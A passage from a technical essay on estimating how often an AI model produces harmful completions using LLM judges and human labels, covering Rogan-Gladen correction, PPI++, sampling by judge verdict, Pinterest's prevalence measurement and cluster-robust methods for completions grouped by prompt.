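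It is less clear how far this applies to today's safety judges, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and answering a question is a different task from recognizing a harmful reply. Dorner and colleagues exempt tasks where judging is much easier than doing. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, their ceiling rises from two to four. In the running example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would make 400 labels worth about 1,020. Such a judge is plausible, though better than nearly all the audited ones described earlier. The sceptic's case is therefore good against an ordinary judge but weaker against judges in general.

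### When Rogan-Gladen needs more labels than no judge

The sceptic's case looks stronger still if the evaluator corrects with Rogan-Gladen. Lee and colleagues compare their corrected rate with the plain human rate from the same number of labels, assuming a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q and an unlimited supply of judge labels. With many human labels, the correction has the smaller variance only if

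**rate × (1 − rate) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²**

For q = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.14, so the correction beats human labels only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If q is below about 0.854, the correction doesn't beat human labels at any rate. To beat them, q must be at least 0.958 when the true rate is 5% and at least 0.995 when it is 0.5%, so roughly speaking, the judge has to err less often than the model misbehaves.

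*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the evaluator a further advantage by assuming they can choose how many truly positive and truly negative items to label. It divides the number of labels that direct human auditing would need by the number the judge-based method needs. For the running example, this ratio is about 0.52 under the variance formulas, so using the judge nearly doubles the labelling work even with an ideal mix. The paper calls the ratio an idealized criterion because finding enough examples of each kind may take extra human screening.

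These comparisons are evidence against the Rogan-Gladen estimator more than against using judges, since PPI++ also uses the human labels to estimate the model's behavior rate directly. The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* imply that, for a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a behavior rate of 5%, Rogan-Gladen needs about three times as many human labels as using no judge, while PPI++ needs a quarter fewer. An evaluator who has human labels on a random sample of the model's outputs therefore loses little by including the judge through PPI++, provided the sample is large enough to estimate how much weight to give the judge, but also gains little when the behavior is rare.

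### Why rare behaviors are hardest

If the true rate is 0.5% instead of 5%, the running example's judge flags 0.4% of completions correctly and nearly 5% wrongly, for an apparent rate of about 5.4%. It would flag 5.0% on a model that never misbehaves. To tell those two models apart with the Rogan-Gladen correction, the evaluator has to know the judge's false alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Estimating that rate precisely enough for the difference between the two apparent rates to equal two standard errors would take about 13,500 labelled harmless completions.

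With 400 labels, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, three times the rate being measured. PPI++ avoids such a large error by giving the judge a very small weight, but then the judge contributes almost nothing. The table shows how much 400 random labels are worth at different behavior rates, with the running example's judge and with the better one.

| True rate | Harmful completions expected in 400 labels | Precision, example judge | 400 labels do the work of | Precision, better judge | 400 labels do the work of |
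|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 80% | 750 | 96% | 1,300 |
| 5% | 20 | 46% | 555 | 83% | 1,020 |
| 1% | 4 | 14% | 440 | 48% | 620 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 7% | 420 | 31% | 520 |

The judges' error rates are the same in every row, but the squared correlation falls with the precision.

Estimates from human labels alone are also imprecise when the behavior is rare. If 0.5% of completions are harmful, an estimate from a random sample of 400 has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, and about 13% of such samples contain no harmful completions. To find a few dozen harmful completions, people would have to read several thousand harmless ones.

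People may also label less accurately when the behavior is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which labelers miss more positives when positives are rare. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a medical crowdsourcing platform, people looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell. Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabeled images, but the researchers varied how common they were among the images on which labelers received feedback. Labelers missed fewer blasts when the feedback images were a balanced mix. The study used cell images rather than chatbot transcripts, but an evaluator who asks people to read 400 replies, two of them harmful, should still expect some lapses, and missing one of the two would halve the estimated rate.

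### A judge that flags nothing

When a behavior is rare and the judge is cautious, the judge may flag nothing. This happened in the batch of 100 conversations from *Catching One in Five* described earlier, where the Rogan-Gladen formula was useless. The paper concludes that a judge that flags nothing can't put any bound on the true rate without independent human data.

That is slightly too strong. If an evaluator already knew that a judge catches at least half of all harmful completions, no flags in 2,000 would limit the true rate to about 0.3%. But that catch rate has to hold for the completions being evaluated, and the same paper shows how badly this assumption can fail. The system's verdict came from a pass-or-fail gate that reacted only to crashes and fixed checks. In 125 of 220 conversations, the underlying judge noted a suspected bug, but the gate failed none of them because nobody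 had connected it to the judge's scores. The system's sensitivity to quality problems was therefore effectively zero, regardless of what the judge detected. A sensible first step after a run with no flags is to feed the system a few completions already known to be harmful.

PPI++ works better when the judge flags nothing in either set. The judge's labels then drop out, and the estimate is the rate found by the human labelers. If they find nothing either, the estimate is zero, but the upper end of the interval should still be above zero. If none of 400 randomly sampled completions is labeled harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence, and that upper bound is the figure to publish.

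### Choosing labels by the judge's verdict

The ceiling of two depends on the evaluator labeling completions at random, as they have so far. A judge too inaccurate to count harmful completions can still be good at finding them. In the running example, 46% of flagged completions are harmful, compared with 1.1% of unflagged ones, so the evaluator finds about forty times as many harmful completions per hour by reading flagged completions as by reading unflagged ones.

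The method is to label a random sample of the flagged completions and another of the unflagged ones, then combine the two with the efficient estimator from the section on PPI:

**rate = F × a + (1 − F) × b**

Here F is the share of all completions that the judge flags, a is the share of labeled flagged completions that people mark as harmful, and b is the corresponding share for labeled unflagged completions. The evaluator now decides how many labels go to each group. Because each group is sampled at random, a and b are unbiased estimates however unevenly the labels are divided, and this requires no assumption about the judge.

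With k₁ labels on flagged completions, k₀ on unflagged ones and N completions in total, the variance is

**variance = F² × a(1 − a)/k₁ + (1 − F)² × b(1 − b)/k₀ + (a − b)² × F(1 − F)/N**

The first two terms come from estimating a and b, and the last from the chance that this set of completions contains unusually many or few flags. Only the first two depend on which completions get labeled. Their sum is smallest when each group receives labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the human labels within it, a rule that survey statisticians call Neyman allocation.

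That product is 0.0875 × 0.498, or 0.044, for the flagged group and 0.9125 × 0.104, or 0.095, for the unflagged group. About 31% of the 400 labels, or 126, therefore go to flagged completions and the other 274 to unflagged ones. If completions are independent, the resulting standard error is about 0.74 points, compared with 0.93 for PPI++ with random labels and 1.09 for human labels alone. The 400 labels now give the precision that about 870 random ones would give without a judge, which is above the ceiling. About 170 labels chosen this way would match 400 random ones without a judge, which is a much better answer to the sceptic than the earlier figure of 280.

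The best division turns out not to depend on the behavior rate. Substituting sensitivity and specificity into the rule gives

**k₁ / k₀ = √[ sensitivity × (1 − specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × specificity) ]**

and with plenty of judge labels the label-saving factor becomes

**1 / [ √(sensitivity × (1 − specificity)) + √((1 − sensitivity) × specificity) ]²**

which is about 2.5 for the example judge whether the rate is 5% or 0.5%. Random labelling loses nearly all its benefit from the judge as the behavior gets rarer, and labelling by verdict keeps it. At a rate of 0.5%, the same 126 and 274 labels give a standard error of 0.23 points, equivalent to about 970 random labels. The judge does have to flag enough completions to fill its share, and here it would flag 129 of the 2,400, which is only just enough.

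An evaluator can also use an earlier audit of the judge, even one done on another model, to decide how to divide the human labels. If the audit's error rates no longer apply, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. Reusing an audit this way is therefore far safer than putting its error rates into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

The estimate is weakest for harm that the judge missed. When 5% of completions are harmful, the 274 labeled completions that the judge didn't flag contain three missed cases on average. At a 0.5% rate they contain 0.3 on average, and about three quarters of such samples contain none. In those samples the estimate is around 0.4%, and the variance formula includes no uncertainty about missed harm. An exact calculation shows that finding no harm in 274 unflagged completions is compatible with missed harm in up to 1% of all completions, twice the true rate.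 Adding this to the 0.4% gives an upper limit of about 1.4%, compared with about 1.6% from finding two harmful completions in 400 labeled at random. If an evaluator mainly needs to show that a rate is below some limit, using the judge's verdicts to choose which completions to label therefore helps less than the standard errors suggest, and the unflagged group should get more labels than the rule assigns to it.

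### Finer groups and very small chances

Judges that give scores allow items to be divided into more than two groups. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) groups items by score and separates the gain due to a good choice of items to label from the gain in the final estimate. It needs no pilot because it uses the judge's scores to estimate how much human labels will vary within each group. If a score s is read as a probability, the item's expected variance is s(1 − s), so items with scores near 0.5 get the most labels.

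This relies on the judge's scores reflecting its uncertainty. In one of the paper's settings, people marked only 77% of the items in the highest-scoring group as positive, so the human labels there still varied a lot. If a judge had scored those items near 1, the group would have been assigned almost no human labels, even though they were needed there.

Grouping by something other than the verdict usually saves fewer labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers two groups, one where the judge predicts human ratings well (a squared correlation of 0.8) and one where it predicts them poorly (0.1). Moving labels to the second group reduces the human budget by up to 12.9%. In the running example, grouping by verdict reduces the labels needed to match PPI++ by about 40%, from 400 to about 240.

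Labeling too few unflagged completions can make the estimate less precise than random labeling without a judge. Suppose an evaluator labels all 210 flagged completions and only 20 of the 2,190 unflagged ones. Each unflagged label then represents about 110 completions, so a single miss among the 20 would add 4.6 points to the estimated rate. The standard error is 2.2 points, twice that of random labeling without a judge. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds the same instability when a language model's stated confidence determines which items people label. Items with near-certain stated confidence get tiny selection probabilities, and dividing by those probabilities inflates the variance. The paper's remedy moves the probabilities closer to uniform, and in its tests this was essentially never worse than uniform sampling.

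### Misleading error rates from a chosen sample

As the section on Rogan-Gladen explained, raw counts from a sample chosen by verdict misstate the judge's error rates. With 126 flagged and 274 unflagged completions, the evaluator should expect roughly these counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Human: shows the behavior | 58 | 3 |
| Human: lacks the behavior | 68 | 271 |
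| Completions each label stands for | 1.67 | 7.99 |

If the evaluator takes these counts at face value, the judge appears to have caught 58 of 61 harmful completions, a sensitivity of 0.95, and passed 271 of 339 harmless ones, a specificity of 0.80. The true sensitivity is 0.80 and the true specificity is 0.95. The evaluator would conclude that the judge raises too many false alarms and rarely misses harm, and might well make it flag less readily. That would be the wrong change, because the judge already misses a fifth of harmful completions.

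Weighting each count by the last row corrects this, as before. The 58 and 3 become about 97 and 24, which gives a sensitivity of 0.80. The 68 and 271 become 113 and 2,166, which gives a specificity of 0.95.

J is 0.75 with either pair of figures, so calculating it would not have revealed the mistake. An evaluator who followed the advice to publish J would have published the correct value alongside the wrong error rates.

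The judge's verdicts can influence the human labels if labelers see the flagged completions first or know which ones were flagged. Shuffling the flagged and unflagged completions together and hiding the verdicts prevents this. Harmful completions also make up 15% of the mixed sample instead of 5%, which should reduce how often labelers miss them because they are rare.

### Sampling by risk at Pinterest

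Pinterest has used a version of this approach daily for over a year, on far more items than any set of test completions contains. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy, so each post counts in proportion to its views.

The system weights each post by its number of views times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. It adds a small constant to the score so that every viewed post has some chance of selection. It draws the day's sample according to these weights, and a language model labels the sampled posts. To compute the estimate, the system divides each post's contribution by its chance of being drawn. It doesn't use the risk score as a label, so a bad score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

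Compared with sampling by views alone, the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times in three policy areas. The absolute rates are confidential, but Dobi and colleagues give a fully specified simulation with 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% break the rule. With 10,000 labels, the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. When they made the score much less informative, the interval widened by 63% and the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to a fifth, but it made the interval 2.9 times as wide because a few unlikely draws with very large weights dominated each estimate.

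Good sampling doesn't remove the labeler's mistakes. Here a language model supplies the labels, so the measured figure is still an apparent rate. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and a labeler has a sensitivity of 0.90 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views, the measured rate would be almost double the true one. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

It normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the bias approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. This is reasonable for spotting changes from week to week, but less so for stating how much harmful content people see, because false alarms could make up nearly a tenth of the published figure without triggering the correction.

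When the correction is needed, it must use error rates weighted by views. Suppose the labeler wrongly flags 1% of little-seen harmless posts and 3% of popular ones, perhaps because popular posts more often come close to violating the policy. Popular posts make up 10% of harmless posts but 80% of their views. The false alarm rate is then 1.2% if every post counts equally, but 2.6% if posts are weighted by views.

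If the true rate is 1% of views and the sensitivity is 0.90, the labeler reports about 3.5%. Correcting with the false positive rate per view returns 1%. Correcting with the false positive rate per post returns about 2.6%, and a larger validation set would only make the evaluator more confident in that wrong estimate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the human validation sample from the same weighted sample as everything else and applying the same weights when calculating the error rates. The same mismatch can arise for a chatbot if a company weights its prompts by how often users send them but audits the judge on a list where each prompt counts once.

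## What changes when completions are grouped by prompt

Most of the standard errors so far assume that completions are independent, but the 2,400 completions in the running example come from only 200 prompts. Accounting for this grouping usually makes a valid interval wider and changes which completions are worth labeling.

### Behavior and mistakes both cluster

A model's true behavior is similar across completions of the same prompt because some requests get harmful help far more often than others. The judge's mistakes are similar too. If a user asks for a threatening letter written by a character in a novel, a judge that mistakes the letter for a real threat may wrongly flag all 12 completions for the same reason.

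Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check answers to science questions against ten-item checklists. The judge got 85 of 1,800 verdicts wrong, or 4.7%, and 25 of those errors were on 5 of the 130 checklist items. A formula that treats the verdicts as independent gives an interval of 3.7% to 5.7% for the judge's error rate. Resampling whole questions gave 2.6% to 6.9%, which is more than twice as wide.

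Clustering can matter even more for ordinary benchmark scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error.

### Two labels per prompt or twelve

Clustering affects human labels even without a judge. If every prompt gets the same number of labels, the variance of the human rate is

**variance = rate × (1 − rate) × [ intraclass correlation / number of prompts + (1 − intraclass correlation) / number of labels ]**

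Suppose the intraclass correlation in the running example is 0.4. If people label two completions from each of 200 prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If they instead label all 12 completions from each of about 33 prompts, they still read about 400 completions, but the standard error is 2.5 points.

More labels from the same prompts reduce only the second term in the brackets. Even unlimited labels from the 200 prompts would leave a standard error of 0.97 points. One label from each of 400 prompts gives 1.09 points, the figure from the earlier sections.

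New prompts can cost more than extra labels, since somebody has to write each prompt and the labeler has to understand it. Survey statisticians balance the two costs with the formula

**labels per prompt = √[ (cost of a new prompt / cost of a label) × (1 − intraclass correlation) / intraclass correlation ]**

At a correlation of 0.4, this gives one label per prompt if a new prompt costs as much as a label, and two or three if it costs four times as much. Labeling all 12 completions makes sense only if a new prompt costs nearly a hundred times as much as a label.

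### Four sources of uncertainty

A judge adds its own errors to the sampling error. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate these sources for an uncorrected average score. They assume n prompts, c completions per prompt, and K judges drawn from a panel of P, with every chosen judge scoring every completion:

**variance = prompt variance / n + completion variance / (n × c) + leftover variance / (n × c × K) + judge variance / K × (P − K) / (P − 1)**

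The last term doesn't depend on n or c, so scoring more prompts or completions doesn't make a strict judge less strict. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, this term made up more than 94% of the variance when one judge scored one completion per task. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges across completions so that lenient and strict ones offset each other. With five judge calls per task, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of repetitions, and rotation reduced that to 20%.

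Rotation removes only differences between judges, not bias that the whole panel shares. The formula also overstates the benefit of extra completions. It counts a judge's trouble with particular prompts as leftover variance, which shrinks as completions are added, but a judge that misreads a prompt will probably misread the next completion from it too.

Human labels remove the judge's average error, including the part that a whole panel of judges would share, but leave four sources of uncertainty. The table divides the variance of the PPI++ estimate in the running example among them. It assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.4 within prompts for both the true behavior and the judge's mistakes, and a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's mistakes when it grades the same completion twice. It also assumes that the prompts the judge misreads are no more harmful than the others.

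| Source | Standard error from this source, in points | Share of variance | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sampling: which prompts the evaluator drew | 0.97 | 65% | More prompts |
| Completion sampling: which answers the model happened to give | 0.62 | 26% | More labels, and to a lesser extent more judge-only completions |
| Repeatable judge error: mistakes the judge would make again on the same completion | 0.30 | 6% | More labels, or a better judge |
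| Judge randomness: verdicts that would change on another run | 0.21 | 3% | More judge runs |

The total is 1.21 points, compared with 0.93 if the completions were independent. The table leaves out mistakes that the judge repeats on every completion of a prompt, because they cancel. A misread prompt raises the flagged share by the same amount in its 2 labelled completions and its 10 judge-only ones, and PPI++ uses only the difference between those shares.

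The judge helps less than it did when completions were independent. Its labels are still equivalent to about 155 extra human labels, but on completions from the same 200 prompts, so they reduce the standard error by only 6%, from 1.29 to 1.21 points. The next table compares several ways of putting in more effort.

| Change to the running example | Standard error of PPI++, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.21 |
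| Ten times as many judge-only completions from the same prompts | 1.20 |
| Unlimited judge runs on every completion | 1.19 |
| People label 4 of the 12 completions per prompt instead of 2 | 1.11 |
| 400 prompts with 6 completions each, one of them labelled | 0.99 |

The last change requires no extra completions and no extra labels, yet it helps more than doubling the human work.

Miller warns against setting the model's temperature to zero to avoid completion sampling, because this can move the variation from completions to prompts, where resampling can't reduce it. In one of his examples, the variance between questions triples. For a rare behavior, it also changes the rate being measured. A model that complies with each harmful request 5% of the time might never comply at temperature zero, because it would always give its most likely answer.

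### Running the judge again

A judge may give different verdicts on the same completion, so some evaluators run it several times and take the majority. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual choice for that pair, but the instability was concentrated in a few pairs. For each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had more than 20% of verdicts against the majority, while at least 8 had none. The majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

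The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on plain refusals are probably more consistent. The test compared the judge only with itself, so a majority vote that stabilizes can still be wrong.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, compared repeated verdicts with human labels. Seven open models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item and under three versions of the prompt. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the correlation between runs on the same item, among items with the same true label, was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten runs therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. As runs are added, this effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.8 it can't exceed 1.25.

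Treating repeated runs as independent can also bias an estimate. Some methods estimate a judge's error rates from repeated verdicts, without human labels. If ten verdicts agree, such a method treats the agreement as strong evidence that they are correct. Zhang and Martinez found that a standard model of this kind underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates in all 42 settings they tried, typically by 0.31. Their version adds a parameter for the correlation between runs. On the balanced items, this raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the true rate from 62% to about 90%. Their version still fails with weak judges. Its estimated rate was off by 34 points on average when J was below 0.2, compared with 3 points when J was above 0.8.

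Adding different judges helps somewhat more than rerunning one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. PPI++ can use a panel's average score, or one judge's average over several runs, as the judge's label, provided the same procedure grades both the labelled and the judge-only completions.

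### What the standard formulas miss

The usual variance formulas for the corrected estimates assume that the labelled completions are independent of one another and that the labelled and judge-only completions are separate samples. Grouping completions by prompt breaks both assumptions. For example, the large-sample result for the Rogan-Gladen estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* requires the labelled and judge-only sets to be independent, but in the running example they share every prompt.

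The next table compares the standard errors from the standard formulas with the real ones for two ways of choosing 400 labels, again with correlations of 0.4. In the last column, people label all 12 completions from about 33 prompts, and only the judge labels the completions from the other 167.

| Method | Standard formula, in points | Real standard error, 2 labels from each of 200 prompts | Real standard error, 12 labels from each of 33 prompts |
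|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.09 | 1.29 | 2.5 |
| PPI++ | 0.93 | 1.21 | 2.2 |
| Plain PPI | 1.34 | 1.43 | 3.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.75 | 1.67 | 4.1 |

When people label every completion for some of the prompts, the actual standard error is 2.3 times what each formula gives, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 60% of the time. With these labels, PPI++ is more precise than the human rate alone, but far less precise than using human labels spread over all the prompts without a judge.

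When the labels are spread out, the standard PPI++ interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a nearly correct standard error because its two false assumptions offset each other. Ignoring the similarity of completions within a prompt makes the standard error too small, and ignoring the cancellation of misread prompts makes it too large. That these errors offset is a coincidence of the chosen correlations. If the judge's mistakes were unrelated within prompts, the real standard error would be 1.98 points instead of 1.67, and the formula's would be too small.

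### Cluster-Robust PPI++

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a variance formula for PPI++ that allows any pattern of similarity within a cluster. The estimate keeps the same form, with λ still the weight on the judge's labels. The new formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them.

Let m be the number of labelled completions and n the number of judge-only ones, counted over all prompts. For each prompt, the method calculates two sums:

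**A = sum over its labelled completions of (human label − rate)**

**B = sum over its labelled completions of (judge's label − apparent rate) − (m/n) × the same sum over its judge-only completions**

A is the prompt's contribution to the error in the human rate. B compares how heavily the judge flagged the prompt's labelled completions with how heavily it flagged the others. Adding up over prompts gives the error of the whole estimate:

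**estimate − rate ≈ (sum of A − λ × sum of B) / m**

Different prompts are independent, so products of terms from two different prompts average to zero. Only the square of each prompt's own contribution, A − λB, remains. Expanding that square gives the variance:

**variance = [ sum of A² − 2λ × sum of (A × B) + λ² × sum of B² ] / m²**

As with ordinary PPI++, this is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

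**λ = sum of (A × B) / sum of B²**

A depends on the unknown rate, so the evaluator first calculates the estimate with λ set to 1, uses it to work out A and the best λ, and then calculates the final estimate. The 95% interval is the final estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In large samples, this estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

For example, all 12 completions for the prompt about the threatening letter are harmless, but the judge flags every one. If people label 2 of them, B is 2 × 0.9125 minus 0.2 × 10 × 0.9125, which is zero, so the judge's errors on this prompt add nothing to the variance. If people label all 12, B is 12 × 0.9125, or about 11, and its square is 120. Ordinary PPI++ squares the 12 deviations separately, for a total of 10.

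The best weight also depends on how people choose which completions to label. If the judge's mistakes have an intraclass correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the best weight rises from 0.37 to 0.67 when people label two completions per prompt, because most of the mistakes cancel. When people label every completion for each prompt they select, the mistakes don't cancel and the best weight falls to 0.24.

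The method assumes that the prompts are independent draws from a larger population and that every completion within a prompt has the same chance of being labelled, regardless of its content or the judge's verdict. The second assumption fails if the evaluator uses the verdicts to choose which completions to label, as the previous section recommended. In that case, the evaluator needs the weighted estimate and can find its interval by resampling prompts, as described below.

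### The television-news test

Broska and Howes tested the method on Japanese television news. The data cover 67,062 video frames, sampled one per second from 2,266 broadcasts, and people had marked which politicians appeared in each frame. They wanted to estimate how often the sitting prime minister was on screen, which was 10.9% of the time. A face recognition system served as the judge. It missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances, and its uncorrected estimate was about 1.8 percentage points too low.

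Frames from the same broadcast were very similar, with an intraclass correlation of 0.71 for the prime minister's presence and 0.50 for the system's mistakes. In each of 2,500 repetitions, the researchers drew 2,266 broadcasts with replacement and revealed only some of the human labels. They revealed labels for whole broadcasts in one design and for individual frames chosen at random in the other. The table shows three of the ten labeling levels they tried. Typical error is the root-mean-square error.

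| Labeling design | Share of frames labelled | Coverage, standard PPI++ | Coverage, Cluster-Robust PPI++ | Typical error, human labels alone, in points | Typical error, Cluster-Robust PPI++, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole broadcasts | 5% | 27% | 88% | 3.18 | 1.36 |
| Whole broadcasts | 15% | 28% | 93% | 1.85 | 0.94 |
| Whole broadcasts | 45% | 28% | 95% | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Individual frames | 5% | 54% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
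| Individual frames | 15% | 38% | 94% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Individual frames | 45% | 29% | 95% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Across all the settings, the standard PPI++ interval contained the true share in 25% to 54% of repetitions. The cluster-robust interval contained it in 93% to 95%, except when the researchers labelled only 5% of broadcasts, which lowered coverage to 88%. When they spread the labels over individual frames, adding labels made the standard interval less reliable, because it kept narrowing while most of the real uncertainty came from which broadcasts were in the sample.

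Spreading the labels also made the estimates much more precise. With 5% of frames labelled, Cluster-Robust PPI++ had a typical error of 0.73 points when the labels were spread over individual frames and 1.36 points when they were concentrated in whole broadcasts. Human labels alone, spread over individual frames, had a typical error of 0.88 points, so spreading the labels mattered more than using a judge. The gap between spread and concentrated labels nearly disappeared once half the frames were labelled.

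Broska and Howes also give a formula for predicting the precision of a labeling plan. Its inputs are the number of clusters, the share of completions labelled, how strongly the labels are concentrated in a few clusters, and the variances and covariances of the human and judge labels, both for single completions and for pairs from one cluster. Over 209 plans, the simulated error was within 5% of the prediction. That test used the true variances and covariances, but an evaluator would have to estimate them from a pilot. The pilot needs at least two labels from some of its prompts, because similarity within a prompt can't be estimated from single labels. If the pilot is small, the predicted variance can even be negative.

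The test doesn't show how well the method works on AI judges. Video frames a second apart are often nearly identical, and some broadcasts contributed hundreds of them, so standard PPI++ should fail less badly with 12 completions per prompt. The derivation doesn't depend on what kind of system makes the predictions, and I expect it to carry over to AI judges when there are enough prompts. It is less clear how many prompts are enough when the behavior is rare.

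### Resampling prompts for the Rogan-Gladen estimator

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is a ratio, and its three inputs are correlated when they come from the same prompts. An evaluator can avoid deriving a new variance formula by using a cluster bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new prompts:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement. Some appear twice or more and others not at all.
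2. Keep all 12 completions of each drawn prompt together with their human and judge labels, and count a prompt drawn twice as two prompts.
3. Recalculate the apparent rate, the sensitivity, the specificity and the corrected rate.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the corrected rates as the interval.

Resampling whole prompts keeps each prompt's labelled and judge-only completions together, so it reproduces both the similarity among completions within a prompt and the cancellation of the judge's errors on prompts it misreads. If the labelled completions come from a separate set of prompts, the evaluator should resample the two sets separately. The procedure also works when the judge's verdict affects which completions are labelled, as long as each completion is selected independently and keeps its weight.

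*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the May 2026 study that matched similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, accounted for grouping only in part. It resampled its 82 papers, but in each repetition it drew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from two independent binomial distributions, based on 61 correct results out of 70 and 91 out of 94. This treats the labelled pairs of comments as independent. If the three false alarms all came from one paper, the binomial distribution would greatly understate the uncertainty in the specificity. Resampling the labelled pairs together with their papers would have accounted for this, provided that the pairs came from those 82 papers.

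*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, accounts for grouping more carefully. It takes the majority verdict from repeated judge runs on each note, then resamples whole consultations because notes from the same consultation share a transcript and a list of facts.

Epidemiologists have dealt with part of this problem in surveys that give some people's responses more weight than others'. In *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022) simulate plausible values for the apparent rate, the sensitivity and the false alarm rate, and put them through the Rogan-Gladen formula. For the lower limit, they combine low apparent rates with high sensitivities and high false alarm rates, and for the upper limit they do the reverse. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true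 rate at least as often as intended.

The method's caution makes its intervals wider. For 1,281 Hispanic participants in a coronavirus survey, the interval ran from 2.4% to 20.0%, compared with 2.4% to 11.8% from a less cautious version. The method also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are estimated from simple random samples separate from the survey, which is untrue when all the labels come from the same prompts. Bayer and colleagues leave cluster sampling to future work, so the bootstrap is probably the most practical choice for an AI evaluation.

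The bootstrap interval, like the simplest Rogan-Gladen interval, is too narrow if the judge happens to catch every labelled harmful completion. Adding Lang and Reiczigel's imaginary observations to each resample should help, though nobody seems to have tested this combination on grouped completions.

### Comparing models on the same prompts

Grouping can make a comparison more precise when two models answer the same prompts. If both models are more likely to comply with the same requests, a sample with unusually many of those requests raises both rates, and much of that error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores prompt by prompt before calculating a standard error.

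The same idea works with corrected rates. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts one model's contribution to its corrected rate from the other's, then calculates the variance from these differences. Suppose the two models in the running example, with true rates of 5% and 9%, have prompt-level rates that correlate at 0.5. With PPI++, the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 2.0 points when the variance calculation ignores the shared prompts and 1.6 when it accounts for them. People still need to label completions from both models.

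### Few prompts, crossed groups and hard prompts

Both the cluster-robust formula and the bootstrap need many independent prompts. The 88% coverage in the television test was with about 113 labelled broadcasts. When Broska and Howes compared the prime minister's screen time between two periods, only about 15 labelled broadcasts came from the later one, and coverage fell to 81%. Their method has no correction for small samples yet.

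The harmful completions can come from only a few prompts even when their total number seems adequate. At a rate of 5% and an intraclass correlation of 0.4, the 20 harmful completions in the labelled subset come from only about 16 of the 200 prompts. If people labelled 12 completions from each of 33 prompts, the harmful ones might come from as few as six prompts. The estimate of the judge's sensitivity would then depend on how it classified completions from those six prompts.

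Some evaluations group completions in two ways at once. Suppose an evaluator combines 50 harmful requests with 4 jailbreak templates to make 200 prompts. Completions that share a request are similar, and so are completions that share a template, because a template that causes judge errors may cause them for every request. The method allows for only one kind of group, so treating each request as a cluster doesn't account for the similarity within templates. Four templates are too few to estimate well how the judge would perform on a fifth, so the evaluator should report the result as a rate for those four.

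The judge's error rates can also depend on how difficult a prompt is. This doesn't bias the overall correction if the labelled subset is random, but it makes corrected rates for single prompts meaningless. With the overall error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a harmful compliance rate of 127% for the misread letter prompt, which the judge flags every time, and −7% for a prompt with no flags.

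Difficulty also matters when some prompts have more completions than others, for example because the evaluator samples difficult requests more often. Those requests then have more influence on the rate if every completion counts equally than if every prompt does. Broska and Howes treat the per-completion and per-prompt rates as different quantities, and their method can estimate either. The evaluator has to choose one and weight the labels and error rates to match, as at Pinterest.
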